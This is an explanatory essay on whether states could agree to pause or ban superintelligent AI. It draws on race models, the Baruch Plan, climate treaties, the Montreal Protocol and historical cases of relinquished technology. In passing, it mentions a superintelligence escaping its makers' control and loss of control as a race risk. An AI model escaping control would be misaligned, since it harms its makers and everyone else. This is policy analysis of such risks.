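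Public statements are weak evidence that a company would keep to a joint pause. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, according to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Taken at face value, these answers suggest an assurance problem, in which each side prefers to pause if the others do. But a company that intended to cheat would also want its rivals to pause, so it would have good reason to give the same answer.

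### What changes with many states?

When more than two states are involved, each can hope that the others will abstain so that it need not. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would join a treaty that no higher authority could enforce. He considered a treaty stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He found that such treaties either attract few members or attract many but achieve little more than countries would have achieved without them.

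A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. In a world of 100 identical countries, each country that shows restraint loses 10 points and gives every country, including itself, 3 points. No country would act alone, because it would lose 7 points overall, but if all 100 did, each would gain 290. Four countries can form a treaty, since each loses 10 points and receives 12. If one left, the other three would each lose 10 points and receive only 9, so they would abandon restraint too, and the country that left would lose its net gain of 2. A fifth country would not join because it already receives 12 points without restraint and would end up with only 5 as a member, so the treaty stops at four.

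If the benefit falls from 3 points to 0.15, a treaty leaves its members better off only once it has 67 of them, and at that size it is stable. But universal restraint would then gain each country only 5 points. A large treaty forms in this case, where little is at stake, because many members have to stay in for any of them to benefit.

Barrett's result depends on assumptions that suit pollution, his subject, better than a dangerous technology. He assumes that countries are identical, that they cannot punish outsiders, for instance by restricting trade, and that each country's restraint helps the others a little, whatever everyone else does. But if a single developer could cause a global catastrophe, restraint by 99 countries would achieve very little while the hundredth kept developing the technology. The hundredth could not free ride (enjoy the others' restraint without restraining itself),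 because by developing the technology it would destroy the benefit for itself too. Where leaders see this and fear the catastrophe enough, they face an assurance problem with many players, and a treaty that includes every state capable of developing the technology can be stable.

Restraint can fail even when a government is fairly sure that each rival will abstain. Suppose one defector is enough to ruin the agreement, and abstaining is worthwhile only for a government that is at least two-thirds sure all the others will abstain. If it is 95% sure of each of seven rivals, and their decisions are independent, it is about 70% sure of them all. With eight rivals the figure falls just below two-thirds, and abstaining is no longer worthwhile. The number of states able to build the technology therefore matters much more than the number that sign the treaty.

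### Racing with less care

Developers also choose how careful to be, and competition can make them reckless even if none of them wants a disaster. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as planned. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

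A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, the team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose *n* teams know nothing about anybody's capability, including their own. A team that slightly lowers its safety level *s* raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and each extra victory is worth *se* to it. But it also adds danger to the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/*n* of the total. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With more teams, each has less chance of winning, and so less to lose by making a victory more dangerous.

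The next table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1.5. At that value, a team can gain up to 1.5 points from ability and up to 1 point from abandoning safety.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
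| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity both raise the danger. So does knowing more about teams' capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Teams without this knowledge have no such reason to take risks. However, at the lower level of enmity, teams that know everyone's capability are slightly safer than teams that know only their own. And if capability counts for much more than risk-taking, extra teams can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

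In the first model, the state with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead assumes that a small lead improves a state's odds without guaranteeing victory, and finds that learning about rivals can raise or lower the risk. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are level may cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues explained in a summary that public knowledge also keeps states from racing out of a mistaken belief that they are behind. Races in which small leads matter a lot are usually the most dangerous. Secrecy about capabilities is therefore not a reliable safeguard, although the first model might seem to support it.

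A state that is behind in a race is more likely to gamble on a risky technology when it is capable and hostility is strong. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when hostility is moderate, or the trailing state is weak, that state will not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. In a laboratory race, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. The participants were not governments, but their behaviour fits the model.

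All these models concern knowledge of how able a rival is. Openness about whether a rival has stopped usually helps. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leader has gone. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going on, each firm continues whatever the other does. When it is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If the firms learn of a stop too slowly, or if each thinks its rival is too unlikely to be rational enough to stop, both may race for ever, making disaster certain.

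Faster detection doesn't always help, though. When trust is moderate, each firm may wait for the other to stop first, because it now loses little by waiting. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and restart development while safety research catches up. Firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high. At levels in between, either behavior can last. Restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress, because one can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Both papers are about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

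### Is AI really a prisoner's dilemma?

In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that any government that took the danger seriously would also see that military and economic dominance was at stake, and that the temptation to break out of an agreement would be too strong. That year an official American commission on relations with China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

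Abraham and colleagues tried to state the disagreement neutrally. Two countries choose between careful and accelerated development, and exactly one of them will build AGI. The winner gets a benefit *A*, the other gets a smaller benefit *B*, and both suffer a catastrophe loss *c* if either hurries. A careful country has a probability *x*, below one half, of beating a hurried one. Hurrying while the other is careful therefore raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds *c*, and in a version of the assurance problem if it is smaller.

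If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, all invented values, the gain from hurrying is 24. Leaders who put the loss from a catastrophe at 10 will race, and leaders who put it at 40 could cooperate. Despite its title, the RAND paper doesn't settle which case is true. It also assumes that somebody will build AGI, so its careful option is a slower race rather than a ban.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argued that the advocates of racing have the payoffs wrong. They started from a prisoner's dilemma and revised it in three steps:

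| Argument | Neither races | Races alone | Both race | Abstains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing adds catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The risks in the first step include loss of control, misuse, preventive war and a breakdown of nuclear deterrence, so making AI obey its makers would not remove them all. A race would also leave less time for safety research at each level of capability. On the second step, they argued that a lead may be too small or too brief to bring world domination, since a rival can steal a finished model or sabotage the project. The last row is an assurance problem.

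Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned that the order of the numbers matters and not their size, but even judged by order alone, the case for restraint depends heavily on the last step. After the second revision, a state facing an abstainer gets 3 whether or not it races, and a state facing a racer does better by racing, so racing never leaves a state worse off. Restraint becomes the better reply to restraint only when they raise the value of mutual abstention from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation reduces the risks and may ease military tension. A sceptic who doubts that rivals can cooperate will not assume those benefits.

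They also declined to say what a state should do if its rival were certain to race, a case they thought unrealistic because a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They denied that a race to AGI was under way in 2025. Governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many leading models openly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, American officials who race because they assume China is racing may create the competition they fear.

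The two sides mostly disagree about estimates. In the RAND model's terms, *Against racing to AGI* puts *c* higher and the gap between *A* and *B* lower than Aschenbrenner would. By this logic, an agreement is possible if leaders come to share the paper's estimates, but very hard to sustain if they don't. Dasdan is more pessimistic, judging conditions for coordinating on AI to be worse than those for successful arms control on most of eight points of comparison, but those are qualitative judgements as well.

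### The Baruch Plan

Governments once negotiated seriously over giving up the most powerful technology of their time. In early 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant, leaving only harmless work to national laboratories. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations. The authority would have a monopoly on dangerous activities and the right to inspect. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the controls were working.

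The order of steps caused much of the trouble, because each side was asking the other to go without the bomb for a time without assurance that its rival was doing the same. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign inspectors and given up its bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons. If the plan had then collapsed, the United States would have had bombs, the knowledge to make more and a good map of Soviet uranium. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, then work out controls later. The Americans would then have given up their weapons without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building some.

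In principle they could have shortened that period by trading small concessions, such as a few inspections for a few dismantled bombs, so that neither risked much at any one step. The American lead made this difficult because the United States could dismantle its bombs in stages, but its scientists would still know how to build them.

Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had not asked for this. A penalty that the guilty party can block will deter nobody, so the demand made sense if Baruch expected cheating. But most Council members were friendly to the United States, so the Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted, and the veto was its main protection. At the end of December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union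 and Poland abstaining. The plan had no effect without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

Scholars disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several accounts written with AI in mind. Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that Moscow rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They inferred that rivals will consider a proposal unfair if it locks in one country's lead, which is a problem for any freeze on AI that leaves the leading country in front. Zaidi and Dafoe blamed a combination of causes, including the growing Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. They also stressed that between 1944 and 1951 powerful people seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive.

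The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), gave more weight to Stalin's determination to have a bomb. If Holloway is right, the two powers were in something like a prisoner's dilemma or worse, and rearranging the steps would not have saved the plan. If Stalin mainly feared being left defenceless halfway through, they were closer to an assurance problem, and a fairer sequence might have helped. The Soviet bomb programme, which Stalin had greatly expanded in August 1945, is consistent with both explanations, because a state that would gladly abstain but does not trust its rival will build the weapon just as a state that wants it regardless will.

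## Is it like coordinating a shift away from fossil fuels?

The Baruch Plan dealt with a weapon, but a ban on AI would also reach deep into civilian industry, so sceptics compare it to the more recent effort to give up fossil fuels. Nearly every government accepts that burning coal, oil and gas heats the planet, yet all of them still allow it. Sceptics argue that if governments cannot give up a technology whose harm scientists have measured, they are unlikely to give up a more promising one over a danger that experts dispute. Sotala and Yampolskiy gave slow climate policy as one reason to doubt that countries would agree about AGI.

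The climate record shows that governments can agree about a danger and still do little about it. Whether the same would happen with AI depends on what held them back and whether those causes apply to a technology nobody has built yet.

### Thirty years of climate agreements

Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, roughly the same share as when governments signed the first climate treaty in 1992. The total amount burned has kept growing. MacroBusiness' *What happened to the global energy transition?* (2026), which draws on the Energy Institute's annual statistics, reported record consumption of oil, gas and coal.

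The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialised countries, which had to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. It set no targets for developing countries. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any treaty of that kind, and President George W. Bush abandoned the protocol in 2001. A country that missed its target had to make up the excess emissions, plus 30%, in the next period, but it could escape this penalty by leaving. Canada ratified the protocol, let its emissions rise far above its target and announced its withdrawal in 2011. China, which had no target, almost tripled its emissions between 1997 and 2012.

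Countries that accepted emissions limits under the Kyoto Protocol mostly kept to them. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, found that all 36 countries that took full part met their targets, nine of them with the help of credits from abroad. Some met their targets easily because the collapse of Soviet-era industry had cut their emissions before anyone signed. Even so, the world's carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and 2012. The limits covered too few countries, so Kyoto is better evidence that states fail to agree than that they cheat.

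The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted almost every country by letting each choose its own target. Governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, but the agreement obliges them only to submit a pledge and renew it every five years, not to meet it. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) noted that the G20 countries, which produce 77% of the world's emissions, were together not on track to meet even their 2030 pledges. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

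The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares these pledges each year with what the Paris goals require. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the latest comparison, puts the world's 2025 greenhouse gas emissions at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2. Current pledges would cut that by 11–15% by 2035 if fully carried out. The best remaining route back to 1.5°C, which first overshoots that limit, requires a cut of 45%. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) gives UNEP's projections for warming by the end of the century as 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C if they continue their present policies.

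Governments did not call for a transition away from fossil fuels as a whole until 2023, at the annual UN climate summit in Dubai. That call is the closest the climate talks have come to relinquishment, and governments have spent much of the time since arguing about whether to repeat it. At the 2025 summit in Belém, Brazil, more than 80 countries asked for a roadmap for the transition. The final text did not mention fossil fuels, and the Brazilian hosts promised to write a roadmap themselves, outside the formal talks. Colombia and the Netherlands then called a separate conference on moving away from fossil fuels, in the Colombian port of Santa Marta in April 2026.

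The next UN summit, in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, was the first since 2009 to end without an overall decision. According to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any wording on fossil fuels, and more than 130 parties refused to accept a text without it. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, Chatterjee and Kung instead blamed the European Union. They argued that it had wrecked a text that many developing countries would have accepted despite its weakness on climate finance.

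UN climate talks run by consensus, so a few fossil fuel exporters can block an agreement, and willing countries have begun making their own pledges. In Antalya, about 80 countries pledged to get 35% of the energy they use from electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Campaigners want a separate treaty on fossil fuels, and Fossil Fuel Treaty's *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance* presented the collapse of the talks as proof that the world needs one.

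### Free riding and lock-in

One cause of this record is free riding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tonne of CO2 does $100 of damage spread over the whole world and that a country could avoid emitting it for $30. The world would gain $70. But if only 2% of the damage falls on that country, it would spend $30 to save itself $2, so it does better to let others make the cuts. A country that suffered 40% of the damage would save $40 and cut even if nobody else did. Few countries suffer anywhere near that share, which is why climate treaties tend to run into the limits that Barrett's model describes.

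Countries keep burning fossil fuels even where the alternatives are cheaper, which free riding doesn't explain. *Kate Hua-Ke Chi looks at why countries struggle to quit fossil fuels* examines this problem. Much of the reason is lock-in, the way past investment keeps a technology in use. A coal power station can run for forty years or more. Once it is built, its owner compares the cost of more coal with the whole cost of a replacement, and coal is often cheaper. Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, calculated that existing power stations, factories, vehicles and buildings would emit about 658 billion tonnes of CO2 over the rest of their working lives. Even after subtracting what they have emitted since, that is well above the 150 billion tonnes that would bring global warming to 1.5°C, according to Global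 Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026).

Jobs, energy security and state revenue also make countries reluctant to give up fossil fuels. In 2025 the Trump administration pledged $625 million to make coal competitive and opened 13 million acres of federal land to mining. Chi thought this would tie coal communities more closely to the fuel. China makes most of the world's solar panels, yet it commissioned 21 gigawatts of new coal power in the first half of 2025 because it also wants a secure supply. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary resisted a European plan to end imports of Russian fuel, which he said would immediately cut the country's output by 4%. The Iraqi government gets about nine-tenths of its revenue from oil. A state like that would have to replace almost all its income to give up fossil fuels, and nobody at the summits has offered to pay for it.

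### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have nevertheless almost completely given up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), an important family of industrial chemicals once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

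Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole. Research flights into the hole were under way that same month, and the results that tied it firmly to CFCs came out later. So governments can act on a disputed danger, at least when acting is cheap. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the US government put the protocol's cost to the United States at $21 billion and its benefit, mostly from avoided skin cancers over many decades, at about $3.6 trillion. Had the country cut CFCs alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. For Kyoto, Sunstein used estimates of $325 billion in costs to the United States and $12 billion in benefits. On CFCs, then, the world's largest economy resembled the country that suffers 40% of the damage, and it had no reason to wait for others to act.

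The world's CFCs also came from a limited number of chemical companies, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter of them. Regulators could count what these companies produced, and governments set the limits in tonnes produced, imported and exported. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) cites the protocol as a case in which shared technical measurements helped states to cooperate. Most of the lead authors work for a company that is developing a method of cooling the planet and would like similar rules for it, but the point is fair.

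The negotiators dealt directly with free riding. The protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country risked making the cuts alone. Members then stopped buying CFCs from outsiders and later stopped selling to them. They also restricted trade in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Outsiders therefore lost more suppliers and customers each time another country joined. Barrett's pessimistic result about large treaties assumes that members can't punish outsiders through trade in this way.

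Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, in 1990, were promised a fund to pay for their switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, once the money was promised. Rich countries have since put several billion dollars into the fund. Members also tightened the limits over time, from halving CFCs to phasing them out completely. Rich countries completed the phase-out in 1996 and the rest did so in 2010.

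Every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances it covers. In their 2022 assessment, the protocol's scientific advisers expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Scientists found that somebody was producing the gas CFC-11 illegally, but not on a scale that threatened the recovery.

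People disagree about how much of this success was due to substitutes. The Breakthrough Institute's *Why Bans of Internal Combustion Engines Don’t Make Sense* argued that technology bans succeed when an affordable alternative is ready and fail when it isn't. It held that companies were already introducing alternatives to CFCs before 1987, which was true for spray cans but not yet for refrigerators or electronics cleaning. DuPont had shelved most of its research on substitutes around 1980 because it saw no market for them, and it resumed only when regulation began to look likely. The prospect of a ban therefore helped produce the substitutes that later made it affordable.

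The Breakthrough Institute's own examples include a legal mandate that worked and one that failed. In 1970 the US Congress ordered a 90% cut in exhaust pollution before carmakers had an affordable way to achieve it. The catalytic converter arrived and pollution fell, although Congress had to postpone one of the targets and the cost was high. Congress also required fuel companies to blend 5.5 billion gallons of fuel from woody plants and crop waste into petrol in 2017, but they managed only 10 million. Legal deadlines seem to achieve very little unless engineers already know roughly where to look for an answer.

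### Solar panels and batteries

Solar power has done more than the wording of summit texts to change how much fossil fuel the world burns, though no treaty has required countries to build solar panels at any particular rate. The cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. Battery prices fell too. When the Breakthrough Institute dismissed bans on petrol cars as symbolic, battery packs cost about $200 per kilowatt-hour, down from $1,000 in 2010. The institute thought the price could reach $100 by 2025, and it came very close. More than one in five new cars sold worldwide are now electric.

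Government money helped bring these prices down, particularly German subsidies for solar power and then Chinese subsidies for manufacturing. But those governments wanted industries and secure energy at least as much as a stable climate, and they didn't need their rivals' consent. The Paris Agreement may have encouraged investors, but it is hard to tell how much, because solar prices were falling steeply before countries signed it.

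The substitutes have begun to displace fossil fuels in electricity generation. *Fossil generation 'substituted' by renewables in 2025 amid electricity tipping point* (Creamer, 2026) reported that low-carbon sources met all of the growth in world electricity demand in 2025, and that renewables, including hydropower, overtook coal as the largest source. But electricity is only part of the energy that people use, so some commentators could read the same annual statistics as proof that the transition was speeding up and others as proof that it was failing. *The energy institute statistical review 2026* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) describes this disagreement.

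The Global Carbon Budget projects that CO2 emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Part of the fall is due to the conflict with Iran, which has made oil scarce and expensive. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gave a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, so the uncertainty is larger than the projected change. The longer trend is more certain, as total CO2 emissions, including those from clearing forests, grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before.

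Expected warming has come down too. *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, published by Tạp chí Môi trường, puts projections at 3–3.5°C when governments signed the Paris Agreement. UNEP now projects 2.6–2.8°C. That drop counts against calling climate policy a complete failure, although the policy still fails by the Paris Agreement's own standard.

### Where a ban on AI would be harder

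Climate damage builds up gradually, so every cut helps. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports that five more years of emissions at the current rate would add about 0.1°C to peak warming. Even the departure of a very large emitter does limited harm. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* covered a UNEP estimate that America's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, along with its other new policies, would add roughly 0.1°C. But if the United States left a ban on superintelligence and built it anyway, the other members' restraint might achieve nothing.

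Even if only some countries stop, they could still delay a dangerous technology. If five countries are able to build a dangerous system and the slowest is six years behind the leader, the other four can delay it by about six years by stopping, or by longer if the slowest had been relying on the leaders' published research and imported chips. If the slowest is only six months behind, the same restraint delays the system by about half a year. By contrast, if four of five equal emitters halve their emissions, the world total falls by 40% even if the fifth makes no cuts.

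Climate policy does include one technology that a single country could impose on everyone. Stratospheric aerosol injection would cool the Earth by spreading reflective particles about 20 kilometres up. Yahav and colleagues accepted that one powerful state could in principle do this alone, but doubted that it could continue against political opposition, since it would have to keep adding particles for decades. Other countries would therefore have time to object, bargain or retaliate, which they might not have with a superintelligence, because its builder might need to succeed only once.

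Substitutes are also a harder problem for AI. A refrigerator without CFCs keeps food just as cold, and a household cannot tell solar electricity from coal electricity. Narrow AI tools for medicine or engineering might provide many of the civilian benefits people hope for from superintelligence, though probably not all of them. Better chips and learning methods for these tools could also make superintelligence easier to reach, whereas building solar panels doesn't make coal plants easier to build.

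There may be no substitute for advanced AI as a source of military advantage. A country that closes its coal plants before its neighbours do may lose some industry, but it doesn't expect them to invade as a result. A government that gives up advanced AI while a rival continues has to consider the risk of military defeat, so only a ban it can check will reassure it.

### Where it would be easier

Lock-in does much to keep fossil fuels in use, but it is far weaker for superintelligence, which does not exist. No town depends on superintelligence for jobs, no government depends on it for revenue, and no users would need a replacement. This advantage applies only to a ban on systems more advanced than today's, because hospitals, banks and armies already depend on existing AI.

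The advantage is also shrinking. Investors have paid for data centres because they expect much more capable systems, and they would lose money if those systems never came. Other industries are starting to depend on that expectation. Chi noted that the Trump administration justified more drilling and coal mining partly by citing the electricity that AI data centres will need. Fewer people would need compensation for a ban in 2027 than for one in 2035.

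A ban would also be easier because AI has few producers. Every country burns fossil fuels, and even China, the largest emitter, accounts for only 32% of fossil CO2. A few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, train the most capable AI models. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. In this respect AI looks much more like CFCs in 1987 than like coal. A first agreement could therefore work without consensus among nearly 200 governments, which negotiators failed to reach in Antalya, and its members could use access to chips as leverage, much as the Montreal Protocol's members used trade in chemicals. The industry may not stay this concentrated, since better methods may allow smaller developers to do the same work with fewer chips.

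People who burn fossil fuels pass most of the damage on to others. António Guterres said of the present floods and fires that "those least responsible are suffering first and worst". A superintelligence that escaped control would endanger its makers too, perhaps before anyone else. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to stop, as the United States had with CFCs. But the American government of the 1980s had an official estimate of the skin cancers its citizens would suffer, and no government has a comparable figure for AI.

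Fossil fuels are, on balance, a poor guide to whether governments could forgo a technology that nobody has built. Governments have kept using coal, oil and gas largely because their economies already run on them and because each country suffers only a fraction of the harm it causes. A ban on superintelligence would face much less of either problem. The climate talks are more useful for showing what kind of agreement to avoid. The Paris Agreement let every country set its own limit, which does some good because emissions cuts add up. The same arrangement for AI would be only as safe as the loosest limit chosen by a country able to build superintelligence. Climate policy offers hardly any evidence about the fear of a rival's military lead, for which weapons treaties are a better guide.

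## Which technologies have been given up, and why?

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by Matthijs Maas, describes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many of their contemporaries thought them inevitable. Maas has collected such cases to test sceptics' frequent claim that nobody has ever given up an important technology. His working list grew to about 160 candidates, but he warned that many of them needed much more analysis.

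The technologies that have been given up range from nuclear weapons to sawmills. Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, planned a 10-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early computer network. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

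Many of these cases are not relinquishment, because nobody rejected the technology as dangerous. The sawmill investors misunderstood the law. Maas attributed the decline of early electric cars partly to American buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, but weak batteries probably mattered more. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think", but moved the money to more practical computing, and AI research continued.

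### Are unbuilt technologies overlooked?

Maas thought that even a long list of abandoned technologies might be incomplete. People remember terrible weapons and failed treaties, but abandoned proposals get little attention. Some decisions left no public record, and some technologies are so absent today that nobody realises they were ever an option. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) points out a similar gap in AI research, which usually examines systems after their release and so reveals little about decisions not to build them.

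Cases of restraint are probably undercounted, but other errors inflate the count. Engineers propose far more weapons than any government could build, so even a long list of rejected proposals is weak evidence of restraint. Some apparent restraint is also false. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing the treaty banning such weapons.

To work out how often restraint succeeds, we would need a complete and accurate list of successes, and also the total number of times governments wanted a dangerous technology, could have built it and seriously considered refusing. If Maas's list contained, hypothetically, 40 genuine cases, the success rate would be 80% out of 50 such decisions but only 10% out of 400. The claim that nobody has ever given up an important technology is easier to test, because one genuine case refutes it.

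### Guns in Japan and ships in China

Bill McKibben cited two historical examples: Japan, which supposedly gave up firearms in the 1600s, and China, which abandoned ocean voyages in the 1400s. Portuguese traders brought muskets to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543. The local lord bought two and ordered a swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a Japanese government text from MLIT. Guns became important in the civil wars that ended with the rule of the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1868). In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American English professor Noel Perrin claimed that the Japanese then stopped using guns for more than 200 years. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

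*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) explains that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's story. A 1588 ordinance required villagers to surrender their firearms and other weapons, but officials mainly restricted the carrying of swords, which marked warrior status. Villagers kept guns for hunting and protecting crops. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had 200. After a major uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them.

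However, villagers rarely shot at people. Howell (2009) argued in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* that for much of the period villagers saw guns as farm tools. Enomoto credited this peace to harsh punishments, courts that settled disputes between villages, and an informal understanding that lords and villagers would not fire on each other.

Perrin may have been partly right about manufacturing. lupusyonderboy's blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (2021) quotes Alexander Astroth's view that the shoguns deliberately ended the making and improvement of guns in the seventeenth century. If so, Japan gave up developing guns but not owning them, and the shoguns probably acted mainly to protect their own power. The halt lasted about two centuries, during which no foreign power seriously threatened Japan. After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate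 and the regional lords hurried to buy modern weapons.

The Chinese case is weaker still. Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming court sent seven fleets under Admiral Zheng He as far as Arabia and East Africa, then stopped. The voyages were very expensive, many officials opposed them, and the court had to defend its northern frontier against the Mongols. It also banned private overseas trade, although merchants kept sailing illegally until it relaxed the ban in 1567. The court cancelled a costly project rather than giving up a technology it thought too dangerous. Sotala and Yampolskiy added that neither country's restrictions lasted, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War.

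In both countries, a single government could decide for everyone. According to *'Please, sir, could I have less?'*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of McKibben's book, he admitted that only authoritarian governments had come close to refusing progress. But since 1945, several democracies have also turned down technologies.

### Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes

Nuclear weapons provide the best evidence that states can give up something important. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today.

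Sweden began studying nuclear weapons in 1945 and could probably have built them in the 1960s. Its military commanders wanted them to stop a Soviet invasion. But they would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional forces, the governing party was divided, and opponents warned that they would make Sweden a target. Swedish planners also expected American help in a war. The government had dropped the idea by 1968, when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and has not returned to it.

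South Korea had less choice. It started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops from the country. American officials found out and threatened to reduce their support, and South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. Taiwan ended its own programme under American pressure in 1988. Neither has built a bomb, but polls in South Korea now regularly find a majority in favour of one.

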